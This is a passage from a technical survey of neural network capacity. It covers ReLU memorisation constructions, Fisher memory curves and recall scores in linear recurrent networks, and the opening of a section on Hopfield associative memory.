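The argument about points on a line does not carry over to ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its total when that total is positive, so two points in the same segment can still produce different outputs. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2017 to fit any $K$ distinct points with $K$ hidden units. They choose a direction along which all the points have different positions and number the points in that order. They give every hidden unit the same input weights, so that it receives the position, and set the biases so that unit $k$ becomes active just before point $k$. The first point then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. This lets them choose the output weights one at a time, each correcting the output at the next point without changing the outputs at earlier ones. The construction needs only $2K+n$ different numbers and works however close together the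 points are.

Adding a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of units needed. In *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved that two hidden ReLU layers of $d_1$ and $d_2$ units can fit any $K$ distinct points with real-valued labels if both widths are multiples of four and $d_1d_2 \ge 4K$. Widths of $2\sqrt{K}$ are therefore enough. Their construction gives each point its own pattern of unit activity across the two layers, so each unit has to help fit many points.

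They also proved an upper limit on capacity, again using points on a line as the hard case. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network is made of connected straight pieces, and labels that alternate between −1 and 1 force it to change slope at nearly every point. One hidden layer of $d_1$ units gives at most $d_1+1$ pieces, so its capacity is at most $d_1+2$ points. For two hidden layers of $d_1$ and $d_2$ units, the limit is $2d_1d_2+d_2+2$ points. A single layer of 200 units has a capacity of at most 202, while two layers of 100 have a capacity between 2,500 and 20,102.

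For data in several classes, a third hidden layer keeps the network small. Yun and colleagues assign a number to each class, fit those numbers with two hidden layers, and use the third to turn each number back into a class. A network with hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units can fit a million points in 1,000 classes, roughly the size of the image collection ImageNet. They remark that this network is surprisingly small compared with those people use.

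The two-layer construction mostly reduces the number of units. For $K$ points with $n$ inputs and one output, it has $4K + (2n+6)\sqrt{K} + 1$ connections, which always exceeds $K$. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so the construction would have about 1.6 million connections. A fully connected layer with one unit per image would have 154 million.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the points may be arbitrarily close. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, cite a proof that a ReLU network needs a number of weights proportional to $K$ to fit every set of $K$ distinct points with arbitrary real labels. (With separated points and a finite list of labels, deep ReLU networks can manage with only about $\sqrt{K}$ weights.)

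The table compares the main constructions, without constant and logarithmic factors, for $K$ points with $n$ inputs and a minimum distance $\delta$.

| Construction | Hidden units | Weights | Condition on the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum, threshold | $K/n$ | the larger of $K$ and $n$ | General position |
| Vershynin, threshold or ReLU | $e^{1/\delta^2}+\sqrt{K}$ | $e^{1/\delta^2}(n+\sqrt{K})+K$ | Unit vectors, separated |
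| Rajput and colleagues, threshold | $1/\delta+\sqrt{K}$ | $n/\delta+K$ | Bounded, separated |
| Yun and colleagues, ReLU | $\sqrt{K}$ | $n\sqrt{K}+K$ | Distinct |

Neither general position nor separation implies the other. Baum's network works for points that almost touch, but its guarantee fails if all the data lie in a plane within a larger space, as separated data may. The choice of condition can matter more than the choice of activation function. If the CIFAR-10 images are in general position, which a little random noise would ensure, Yun and colleagues' network needs only 106 ReLU units in a single hidden layer to fit them.

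### What the definition has in its favour

Memorisation capacity is measured in training examples. If an architecture has a capacity of 50,000 under some condition, then for every training set of up to 50,000 examples that meets the condition, some setting of the weights gives zero training error, whatever the labels. A count of the functions an architecture can compute does not guarantee this, because even a large set of functions might not produce every labelling of a small dataset.

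This guarantee helps researchers judge whether a learning algorithm has stopped at a poor solution. They need to know the lowest error the network could have reached, which is hard to work out for nonlinear networks. Yun and colleagues point out that this error is zero for any dataset within the network's memorisation capacity. The guarantee also helps explain why, as Zhang and colleagues found, common image classifiers can fit their training images even when the labels are replaced with random ones.

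"Memorising" a dataset in this sense means reproducing its labels, not storing its inputs. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) compares the two for a model with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. The model fits the labels once it has as many trained weights as examples. Reconstructing the training inputs from the weights is feasible only when the number of weights exceeds the number of examples multiplied by the number of values in each input. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, those thresholds are 50,000 and about 154 million weights.

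### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A fair criticism of the definition is that it requires only that suitable weights exist, and training might never find them. Vershynin acknowledges that the theorem does not help explain stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. The proof instead computes the weights directly from the data.

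Yun and colleagues partly answer this for training that starts at a small distance $\varepsilon$ from weights that fit the data exactly. Under mild conditions on the error measure, stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps soon reduces the excess error from order $\varepsilon^2$ to order $\varepsilon^4$, and the weights remain within $2\varepsilon$ of the exact solution. The result holds for any exact solution at which the error is differentiable, whether or not it was constructed by hand. But it assumes that training has already come close to such a solution, and Yun and colleagues cannot rule out that the weights later oscillate or move away.

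Another reply is to replace gradient descent with an algorithm that is certain to work. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024) describes one that builds a network with two hidden layers for any finite dataset with two classes. It terminates with probability 1, and for separated classes its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. This answers the worry that the weights might exist but be impossible to find in reasonable time. Little follows from it about networks trained in the ordinary way.

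### Labels that are easier than the worst case

Requiring a network to fit *any* labels is a strict condition, because one impossible labelling is enough to lower the capacity. A single threshold unit with 100 inputs and a bias can produce every labelling of 101 points in general position. At 150 points it fails on about one labelling in 100,000, and at 202 points it can produce exactly half of them. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the general rule that a unit with many inputs can produce almost all labellings of nearly twice as many points as it can fit under every labelling.

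Real labels are usually much easier to fit than random ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers of different widths on subsets of CIFAR-10. The networks fitted the true labels across a broad range of widths, but with random labels they needed to be wider as the training set grew. The networks needed to be wider still when the images also consisted of random pixels.

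Memorisation capacity fixes the architecture and lets the data vary, but engineers usually have the data first and choose a network to suit them. Dirksen and colleagues therefore ask how large a network has to be for one particular dataset. They measure the dataset's difficulty by its mutual covering number, which counts the balls needed to cover both classes. Each ball is centred on a point of the class it covers, and its radius can grow almost to the distance of the nearest centre in the other class. Large balls can cover the points far from the border between the classes, and only the points close to it need small ones. If the classes form compact groups, a few balls may cover a million points.

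The algorithm turns such a covering into a network:

1. It draws random hyperplanes until at least one separates each pair of points with opposite labels. Each hyperplane becomes a unit in the first hidden layer.
2. It picks a random point of one class and adds a unit to the second hidden layer. This unit counts the first-layer units that are off for the chosen point and on for the current input, and is active if the count is lower than for any point of the other class. Its active region is roughly a ball around the chosen point that extends to the nearest point of the other class.
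3. It crosses off every point in that region and repeats the second step until none remain. The output unit then checks whether any second-layer unit is active.

With high probability, the second layer has no more units than the class has balls in the covering. The width of the first layer depends on the distance between the classes and the size of the pieces. Neither bound contains the number of examples, so a network of fixed size can fit two infinite sets of points if their covering is finite. No result about memorisation capacity could guarantee this, because every threshold network fails on some labelling once the number of points exceeds a finite limit.

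For an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-circles, the necessary width stopped growing at around 800,000 examples. The gains on real images were uneven. With MNIST handwritten digits, the second layer levelled off for telling 1 from 9, but kept growing almost in proportion to the data for telling 1 from 8. The networks for CIFAR-10 were very large relative to the number of images. Dirksen and colleagues suggest that the datasets may be too small to show the levelling off, or that noise makes the classes overlap.

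Their measure can also be large when the data are easy to separate. If the two classes lie on parallel lines, and each point is closer to the other line than to its neighbours on its own, every point needs its own ball. The algorithm then uses one unit per point, although a single threshold unit could separate the classes. The covering number therefore gives only an upper bound on the size of network the data need.

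Some architectures cannot fit every labelling of a set of distinct points. A translation-invariant image classifier gives the same output when a picture shifts sideways, so it cannot give a picture and its shifted copy different labels. If the points only have to be distinct, its memorisation capacity is therefore 1, no matter how many weights it has. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, avoid this by measuring the distance between two images after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible, so that shifted copies count as one point. When they added three shifted copies of every image to MNIST and CIFAR-10, a fully connected network needed about four times as many second-layer units as the invariant network needed filters (shared sets of weights).

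They also varied the proportion of images that the network had to fit. Requiring it to fit only 95 per cent of MNIST roughly halved the size of the second layer. Up to about 90 per cent, each additional filter fitted several more images, but after that nearly every image needed its own filter. For CIFAR-10, this began at about 40 per cent. Many of the filters needed for an exact fit therefore go to a minority of the MNIST digits but to most of the CIFAR-10 photographs, at least in networks built this way.

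## Capacity as the recall of past inputs from the current state

With fixed weights, a feedforward network's output depends only on its current input, however many examples those weights can fit. A recurrent network's state also depends on earlier inputs, and measures of recall quantify how much of the input sequence one can recover from the state at a single moment.

Interest in the recall of past inputs came partly from echo state networks. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, left a network's internal weights at their random starting values and trained only the readout, by linear regression. In one example, a sparsely connected network of 100 units received a slow sine wave, and the readout was trained on 200 time steps to output half the wave's seventh power. Its mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. But a readout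 can use only what the state still contains, so the usefulness of such a network depends on how far back its state retains information about past inputs.

### The recall score

Most of the theory concerns the linear network that White and colleagues studied,

$$\mathbf{x}(n) = \mathbf{v}\,s(n) + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}(n-1) + \mathbf{z}(n).$$

The input $s(n)$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of all earlier inputs. The vector of input weights $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, so the total power of the input does not depend on the number of units $N$. The recurrent weights $\mathbf{W}$ carry the previous state forward, and $\mathbf{z}(n)$ adds fresh noise of variance $\varepsilon$ to every unit at every step. White and colleagues also require old activity to die away. They write $\alpha$ for the squared size of the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{W}$ and keep it below 1. (An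 eigenvalue is the factor by which $\mathbf{W}$ multiplies a pattern of activity that it otherwise leaves unchanged.)

For each delay $k$, a separate linear readout $y_k(n)=\mathbf{u}_k^T\mathbf{x}(n)$ tries to reproduce $s(n-k)$. As Tiňo and Rodan (2012) recount in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, Jaeger scored the result by the squared correlation between the two:

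$$MC_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}^2\big(s(n-k),\,y_k(n)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_k)}.$$

White and colleagues instead use the average product of $s(n-k)$ and $y_k(n)$, which they call the memory function $m(k)$. *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (2016) subtracts the smallest possible relative error from 1. For the best linear readout, the covariance between output and target equals the variance of the output, so all three scores agree. Jaeger adds up the scores from delay 1 to get the linear recall capacity, while White and colleagues start from delay 0, so the two totals can differ by up to 1.

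An input from $k$ steps ago appears in the current state along the direction $\mathbf{p}_k=\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{v}$. If $\mathbf{C}$ is the covariance matrix of the state, ordinary least squares gives the readout $\mathbf{u}_k=\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k$ and the score

$$m(k)=\mathbf{p}_k^T\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k.$$

### The sum rule

The state's variation has two sources, the inputs and the noise:

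$$\mathbf{C}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\mathbf{p}_k\mathbf{p}_k^T+\varepsilon\,\mathbf{C}_n,\qquad \mathbf{C}_n=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\mathbf{W}^k(\mathbf{W}^k)^T.$$

Each score equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k\mathbf{p}_k^T$. Adding up the scores therefore brings the input part of $\mathbf{C}$ back together, and that part is $\mathbf{C}-\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n$:

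$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}m(k)=\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{C}-\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n)=N-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{C}_n.$$

Without noise, the total is exactly $N$. The subtracted term grows steadily with the noise and approaches $N$ when the noise is much stronger than the signal. Because no score can exceed 1, a linear network of 100 units can reproduce at most 100 past inputs perfectly.

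Ganguli and Sompolinsky, in *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing*, state the noiseless rule for any $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, but it holds only if the directions $\mathbf{v},\mathbf{W}\mathbf{v},\dots,\mathbf{W}^{N-1}\mathbf{v}$ are independent. If each of 100 units keeps $\sqrt{0.9}$ of its own activity at each step and ignores the others, every input arrives along the same direction, and the state amounts to one running total. Even without noise, the latest input then scores 0.1, the one before it scores 0.09, and the scores for all inputs sum to 1. According to *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, later work showed that the noiseless total always equals the number of independent directions.

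Networks with the same total can also have very different curves. In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, one coupling strength between units gave better recall at delays below five, while another gave better recall at longer delays. White and colleagues therefore measure the delay at which $m(k)$ first drops below one half, and call a network's capacity extensive if this delay grows in proportion to $N$.

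### Delay lines

The simplest memory of this kind is a delay line. The input enters the first unit only. At every step, each unit passes its activity to the next unit, multiplied by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, and the last unit's activity disappears. The input from $k$ steps ago therefore sits in unit $k+1$ with power $\alpha^k$. That unit also contains its own fresh noise and what remains of the noise from earlier units, with a total variance of $\varepsilon(1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^k)$. The score is the signal's share of the unit's variance:

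$$m(k)=\frac{\alpha^k}{\alpha^k+\varepsilon\,\dfrac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}}\qquad (k<N).$$

With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the score is 0.99 for the current input, 0.84 at delay 10 and 0.58 at delay 20, and it first falls below one half at delay 23. Without noise, a line of 100 units would recover the last 100 inputs perfectly. With this small amount of noise, the scores add up to only about 24.6, and making the line longer adds almost nothing.

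The noiseless figure depends on large readout weights. By the last of the 100 units, the signal has shrunk to about 1/184 of its original size, so the readout has to multiply it by about 184, which amplifies any noise in that unit by the same factor. Slower decay reduces both the weights needed and the amplification of noise. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the score at $\varepsilon=0.01$ doesn't fall to one half until delay 99, and the total for 100 units rises to about 69.

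A delay line fails if it loses a single unit, since no signal gets past the gap. White and colleagues avoid this by passing the signal along a sequence of $N$ mutually perpendicular patterns of activity, each involving many units. This distributed version has the same scores as the simple line.

### Random networks

White and colleagues next took $\mathbf{W}$ to be $\sqrt{\alpha}$ times a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the state without changing its length. No input ever drops off the end of such a network. Inputs older than $N$ steps linger and interfere with recent ones. For a large network at fixed noise, the score is

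$$m(k)=\frac{\alpha^k}{\alpha^k+\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)}.$$

At the settings of the earlier example, it comes close to the delay line:

| Network, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $m(0)$ | $m(10)$ | $m(20)$ | First delay below ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay line | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 23 |
| Large random orthogonal network | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 22 |

The delay line keeps improving as decay slows and $\alpha$ rises towards 1, but in the orthogonal network slower decay also makes noise last longer. For small noise, the best value there is $\alpha\approx1-e\varepsilon$, where $e\approx2.72$, which keeps scores above one half up to a delay of about $1/(e\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 37 steps, regardless of the number of units. In simulations with 400 units and much weaker noise ($\varepsilon=10^{-4}$), recall peaked at $\alpha=0.98$.

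Recall in orthogonal networks does become extensive if $\varepsilon$ and $1-\alpha$ both shrink in proportion to $1/N$. Reducing the noise this much only keeps the signal-to-noise ratio in each unit constant, because the input's total power of 1 is spread over $N$ units and each receives about $1/N$ of it. These results are approximate, since White and colleagues treat $\mathbf{W}$ as if it changed at random at every step, but their simulations agree with them except when $\alpha$ is very close to 1.

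Random networks with independent Gaussian weights did much worse, although earlier work had claimed that almost any stable network could hold long input sequences. By the sum rule, a noise-free Gaussian network with fast enough decay probably does recover its last $N$ inputs, but the readout weights this requires grow exponentially with $N$, which makes the capacity unusable in a large network. Raising $\alpha$ towards 1 reduces the readout weights but makes the scores fluctuate strongly, and adding noise did not produce extensive recall either. All of this is based on simulations, not a proof. According to Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, Jaeger's own experiments with noise support the same conclusion. Jaeger attributed the loss of memory to the directions $\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{v}$ crowding into a small part of the state space, so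 that a readout needs large weights to tell them apart. Nearly orthogonal networks avoid this crowding.

White and colleagues also deleted units from orthogonal networks. Recall fell only a little if they retrained the readouts afterwards, but substantially if they did not. A brain that worked this way would have to relearn its readouts fairly quickly whenever it lost neurons.

### The Fisher memory curve

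Recall scores judge the state by one particular task, linear reconstruction. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, replaced the task with a question about sensitivity. Suppose that the input $k$ steps ago had been slightly different. Because of the noise, the current state is a random draw from some probability distribution, and the changed input shifts that distribution. The Fisher memory curve $J(k)$ measures how distinguishable the shifted distribution is from the original:

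$$J(k)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial s(n-k)^2}\log p\big(\mathbf{x}(n)\,|\,\text{all past inputs}\big)\right].$$

For the linear network with Gaussian noise, this takes only a few lines to work out. Given the inputs, the state is Gaussian with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}=\sum_k s(n-k)\,\mathbf{p}_k$ and covariance $\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n$. Up to a constant, the logarithm of its density is

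$$-\tfrac12(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^T(\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n)^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The input $s(n-k)$ affects only the mean, and does so linearly. Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives

$$J(k)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbf{p}_k^T\mathbf{C}_n^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k.$$

The result does not depend on the inputs, so the curve describes only the network and its noise. The mixed second derivative for two inputs, $k$ and $l$ steps ago, gives the interference between their traces.

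Fisher information also limits how precisely a past input can be estimated. When all the other inputs are known, no unbiased estimate of $s(n-k)$ can have a variance below $1/J(k)$. Lee tested this in simulated linear networks and found error variances within about 3 per cent of the theoretical value. When an input could only be $+1.5$ or $-1.5$ and the Fisher information was 0.255, the best linear rule identified the input about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

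An input arrives with a signal-to-noise ratio of $1/\varepsilon$. Ganguli and colleagues measure total memory relative to this, which amounts to $J_{\mathrm{tot}}=\varepsilon\sum_k J(k)$.

### Normal networks and the bound of N

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. All symmetric and all orthogonal matrices are normal. Ganguli and colleagues proved that every stable network with a normal matrix has a total of exactly 1, regardless of its size.

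The activity of a normal network splits into $N$ independent modes. Suppose that mode $i$ receives a share $q_i$ of the input's power and keeps a fraction $a_i$ of its power at each step. After $k$ steps, $q_i a_i^k$ of the signal is left, while the noise in the mode has built up to $\varepsilon/(1-a_i)$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon J(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(1-a_i)\,a_i^k.$$

Summing over all delays turns each term into $q_i$, and these shares add up to 1. A slow mode holds the signal for longer but accumulates more noise in exactly the same proportion. The choice of normal network therefore affects only how a fixed amount of information is spread over time.

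In any linear network, the total is at most $N$. Lee gives a short proof. The total can be written as $\mathbf{v}^T\mathbf{M}\mathbf{v}$, where

$$\mathbf{M}=\sum_k(\mathbf{W}^k)^T\mathbf{C}_n^{-1}\mathbf{W}^k,\qquad \mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf{M}=\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf{C}_n^{-1}\mathbf{C}_n=N.$$

The eigenvalues of $\mathbf{M}$ are never negative and add up to $N$, so no input direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 can yield more than $N$. The average over all directions is 1, so if some directions yield more than 1, others must yield less.

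Most non-normal networks stay far below the bound. Lee distorted rotations of a 32-dimensional state to varying degrees. With mild distortion, the best input direction had a total of about 1.8. With the strongest distortion, the best direction's total reached 7.7, less than a quarter of the maximum, and the worst direction's was 0.0008.

### Why order N needs amplification

A delay line can get much closer to $N$ if it amplifies its signal. White and colleagues ruled this out by keeping $\alpha$ below 1, to stop activity from growing exponentially with the length of the line. Let each step multiply the signal's power by a gain $g$ of any size. Then

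$$\varepsilon J(k)=\frac{g^k}{1+g+\dots+g^k}\qquad(k<N).$$

According to Ganguli's slides *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, the total stays bounded as the line grows if the gain is below 1, grows like $\log N$ if the gain is exactly 1, and grows in proportion to $N$ if the gain is above 1.

| Power gain per step | Total, 100 units | Total, 1,000 units |
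|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 11.9 | 93.7 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 500.8 |

Amplification helps because the signal enters at the start of the line, while noise enters everywhere along it. By unit 50, the signal has been amplified 49 times, but noise that entered at unit 40 has been amplified only ten times. In a normal network, every mode affects signal and noise alike, so the signal cannot gain this advantage.

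How much amplification is enough? Write $P_k=\|\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{v}\|^2$ for the power that an input still has after $k$ steps. In every linear network,

$$\varepsilon J(k)\le\frac{1}{1/P_0+1/P_1+\dots+1/P_k},$$

and a delay line with the same sequence of powers reaches this limit. For the curve to stay above a fixed level throughout the line, the sum of the $1/P_j$ has to stay bounded, so the power must grow faster than in proportion to the delay. If $P_k=(k+1)^2$, for example, $\varepsilon J(k)$ never drops below 0.6 before the end of the line. A line of 100 units then has a total of at least 60, at the price of making its signal 100 times larger.

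Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a network with order-$N$ memory must contain a feedforward structure that amplifies its input in this way for about $N$ steps. The input must also enter at the start of this structure. The wiring diagram can still look entirely recurrent, because the structure can be a chain of activity patterns instead of single units. A pure delay line retains nothing of an input after $N$ steps. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) describes a modified chain whose components also feed back to themselves. This chain comes close to the delay line's values up to step $N$ and retains some information beyond it.

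### Saturating units

Real units cannot amplify a signal indefinitely. For networks whose units saturate, Ganguli and colleagues lowered the bound from $N$ to order $\sqrt N$.

This is because signals from all delays share a limited amount of power. Suppose a network operates linearly as long as no unit's activity exceeds 1 in size. Its $N$ units then have a total power of at most $N$, so $P_0+P_1+P_2+\dots\le N$. The limit on $\varepsilon J(k)$ is loosest when all delays up to $k$ have equal power, which gives $\varepsilon J(k)\le N/(k+1)^2$. $\varepsilon J(k)$ also cannot exceed 1. The first $\sqrt N$ delays therefore contribute at most $\sqrt N$ to the total, and all later delays together contribute at most about as much again. With 10,000 units, the total cannot exceed roughly 200.

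Ganguli and colleagues showed that networks whose connections fan out can retain an input for on the order of $\sqrt N$ time steps, where $N$ is the number of units. In the design on Ganguli's slides, layer $k$ has about $k$ units, and each unit averages the layer before it. The signal's total power grows as the layers widen, but no single unit has to respond more strongly. About 9,000 units make 135 layers. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, as it might in a brain, the network retains its input for 1.35 seconds.

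### How the two measures are related

Ganguli describes the two measures as dual views of memory, one about using the present to reconstruct the past and the other about the past's power to change the present. Their formulas differ only in the covariance matrix. With $\mathbf{G}=\sum_k\mathbf{p}_k\mathbf{p}_k^T$ for the variation caused by the inputs,

$$m(k)=\mathbf{p}_k^T(\mathbf{G}+\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n)^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k,\qquad J(k)=\mathbf{p}_k^T(\varepsilon\mathbf{C}_n)^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k.$$

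All other inputs count as a disturbance in the recall score, because the readout is not given their values. The Fisher curve is calculated with those values known, so the only disturbance is the noise.

Tiňo and Rodan compared the Fisher curve with Jaeger's score for the same network without noise, which is $MC_k=\mathbf{p}_k^T\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{p}_k$. Under some conditions on the matrices, they proved that

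$$MC_k=\varepsilon J(k)+\text{a positive remainder}\qquad(k>0).$$

The remainder is positive because noise enters the network from every direction, whereas the input enters only along $\mathbf{v}$. Noise of the same strength therefore disturbs the state at least as much as the other inputs do. For a normal network that satisfies the sum rule, the scores add up to $N$ and the Fisher terms to 1, so the remainders come to $N-1$. (The paper prints $N-\varepsilon$, which is the same when the noise variance is 1.)

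Tiňo and Rodan's result sets a noiseless measure against a noisy one. With noise in both, a simple inequality connects them. If one did know all the other inputs, the best estimate of an input with variance 1 would have an error of $1/(1+J(k))$. Not knowing them can only make matters worse, so

$$m(k)\le\frac{J(k)}{1+J(k)}.$$

In a delay line, different inputs occupy different units, so they do not interfere, and the two sides are equal. The score drops below one half exactly where the Fisher information drops below 1, which happens at delay 23 in the example with $\alpha=0.9$.

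This explains why White and colleagues needed ever weaker noise for orthogonal networks. An orthogonal network is normal, so its Fisher information across all delays adds up to $1/\varepsilon$. A recall score of one half requires a Fisher information of at least 1, so at $\varepsilon=0.01$ at most 100 delays can reach that score, however large the network is. The most that White and colleagues found was about 37.

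Amplification improves recall as well. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, a line of 100 units with a power gain of 1.1 has a score of at least 0.9 at every delay up to 99. The signal is about 112 times as large at the last unit as at the first, so the result holds only if the units stay linear over that range.

This distinction depends on noise. Lee cites a result by Hermans and Schrauwen that noiseless recall depends only on the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{W}$. Two networks with the same eigenvalues, one normal and the other non-normal, can therefore score the same on Jaeger's measure but very differently on the Fisher measure.

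### Matrix states and external memory

Renanse and colleagues extended the Fisher curve to networks whose state is an $N\times N$ matrix instead of a list of numbers. The state follows

$$\mathbf{X}(n)=\mathbf{U}^T\mathbf{X}(n-1)\mathbf{V}+\mathbf{W}s(n)+\mathbf{Z}(n),$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ carry the old state forward and $\mathbf{W}$ now distributes the input. They proved that total memory relative to the input is at most $N^2$. They leave open whether any such network comes close to this bound.

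Writing the entries of $\mathbf{X}$ as one long list gives an ordinary linear network with $N^2$ units, so the capacity bound is still one per unit. But a matrix network has fewer recurrent weights. With $N=10$, it has 100 units and 200 recurrent weights, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted network of the same size.

Renanse and colleagues also concluded that matrix networks do worse than ordinary ones, with a total strictly below 1, when $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ are normal and activity dies away. That appears to be mistaken, because the connection matrix of the equivalent network with $N^2$ units is then also normal, which makes its total exactly 1. The two totals differ because noise that entered $k$ steps ago has passed through both $\mathbf{U}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ exactly $k$ times, but the paper sums the effects of the two matrices separately and multiplies the sums. This adds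 terms for noise that passed through them different numbers of times. If each matrix keeps 90 per cent of the power in every mode, the paper's formula gives a total of about 0.05.

Renanse and colleagues then added an external memory, a queue of past states that the network reads at each step. With a single slot, the network adds its state from two steps ago to the current one. The formula for the Fisher curve gains several terms, which they take as evidence of higher capacity, though they acknowledge that general bounds are hard to prove. The extra terms do not establish higher capacity, since the stored state brings back old noise along with old signal. The one-slot network is also never stable. A mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ follows $x(n)=\lambda x(n-1)+x(n-2)$, whose two growth factors multiply to −1, so at least one of them has a size of 1 or more and the infinite sums in the formula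 need not converge. Better evidence comes from experiments, in which adding external memory improved a trained matrix network on copying and recall tasks.

### The case for measuring recall

The main argument for these measures is that only they account for time and noise. The delay lines with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 have the same architecture, and therefore the same expressive and memorisation capacities. Yet at the same noise level, one loses half of an input within 23 steps, while the other retains 90 per cent of it after 99. This difference matters more than the number of functions the architecture could compute to anyone who wants to know whether a network can use the start of a sentence at its end.

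Biology gives another reason to care about time, because people can remember a phone number for seconds even though single neurons, as Ganguli points out, lose their inputs within milliseconds. Theories in which activity settles into a stored pattern explain how a brain might hold one item, but they don't easily explain how it holds a sequence. Ganguli and colleagues also applied the Fisher measure outside neural networks, showing that a flowing fluid can retain a memory of past disturbances by temporarily amplifying them.

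Renanse and colleagues value the Fisher measure because it works for any kind of state, provided one can write down the state's probability distribution. They rank memorisation capacity higher because the Fisher measure captures sensitivity rather than how much data a network can map correctly. Recall scores also have limits, including a dependence on input scale in nonlinear networks. Nonlinear readouts can sometimes recover inputs from more than $N$ steps back.

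The theory has helped researchers choose starting weights for training. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, trained nonlinear recurrent networks that began either as delay lines or as normal networks. One task was to reproduce ten digits at the end of a 500-step sequence. Of 462 training runs that started from a simple delay line, only 46 reached less than half the error of a random baseline, but none of the 594 runs from each normal starting point did. Delay lines also did better in most of the other tests, including language modelling. Orhan and Pitkow suggest that nonlinearity harms memory much as noise does, because it makes overlapping inputs harder to separate. Qin and Sharpee, in *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, follow Fisher information as it spreads between several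 groups of units. They report that starting weights chosen by this measure speed up training and improve memory for sequences.

Lee's experiments show that training can also find a good input direction without computing the Fisher information. Lee held the recurrent weights fixed and trained only the input weights and the readout to identify one earlier input. The learned direction typically captured more than 99.8 per cent of the Fisher information available for that input.

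An existing readout may be unable to use the information in a network's state, even when the Fisher information is high. In the same networks, a separate group of units stored the signal, and its activity kept rotating after the input ended, with no further noise. The rotation left the Fisher information unchanged. A readout trained at one moment was right 77 per cent of the time at that moment but only about 50 per cent at others, no better than guessing. Refitting the readout restored 77 per cent accuracy.

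## Capacity as the number of patterns a network can restore

A recurrent network can hold recent inputs in its state, but it can also store patterns permanently in its weights. An associative memory stores patterns this way and uses its changing state to restore one from a damaged cue. Hertz, Krogh and Palmer's textbook on neural computation gives the example of a network that stores facts about famous scientists. The cue "evolution" should be enough to recall everything about Darwin, and "E = mc³" should still recall Einstein despite the error.

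### The Hopfield network

The standard model is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. It has $N$ threshold units, all connected to one another, whose outputs are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. To store $K$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^K$, each a list of $N$ such values, one sets the weights by the outer-product rule:

$$w_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu.$$

The weight between two units is positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they disagree in most. Storing another pattern adds one term to each weight. For recall, the units start with the values of the cue. They then update one at a time in random order, each taking the sign of its total input $\sum_j w_{ij}s_j$, where $s_j$ is the current output of unit $j$, until the outputs stop changing.

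With a single stored pattern, the input to unit $i$ is $\xi_i$ times the difference between the share of cue bits that are correct and the share that are wrong. If 30 per cent of the bits are wrong, the input is $0.4\,\xi_i$, which has the correct sign, so every unit takes its correct value when it updates. If more than half the bits are wrong, the network settles into the pattern with every sign reversed, which is also stable.

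Hopfield showed that the updates never raise the energy

$$E=-\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}s_is_j,$$

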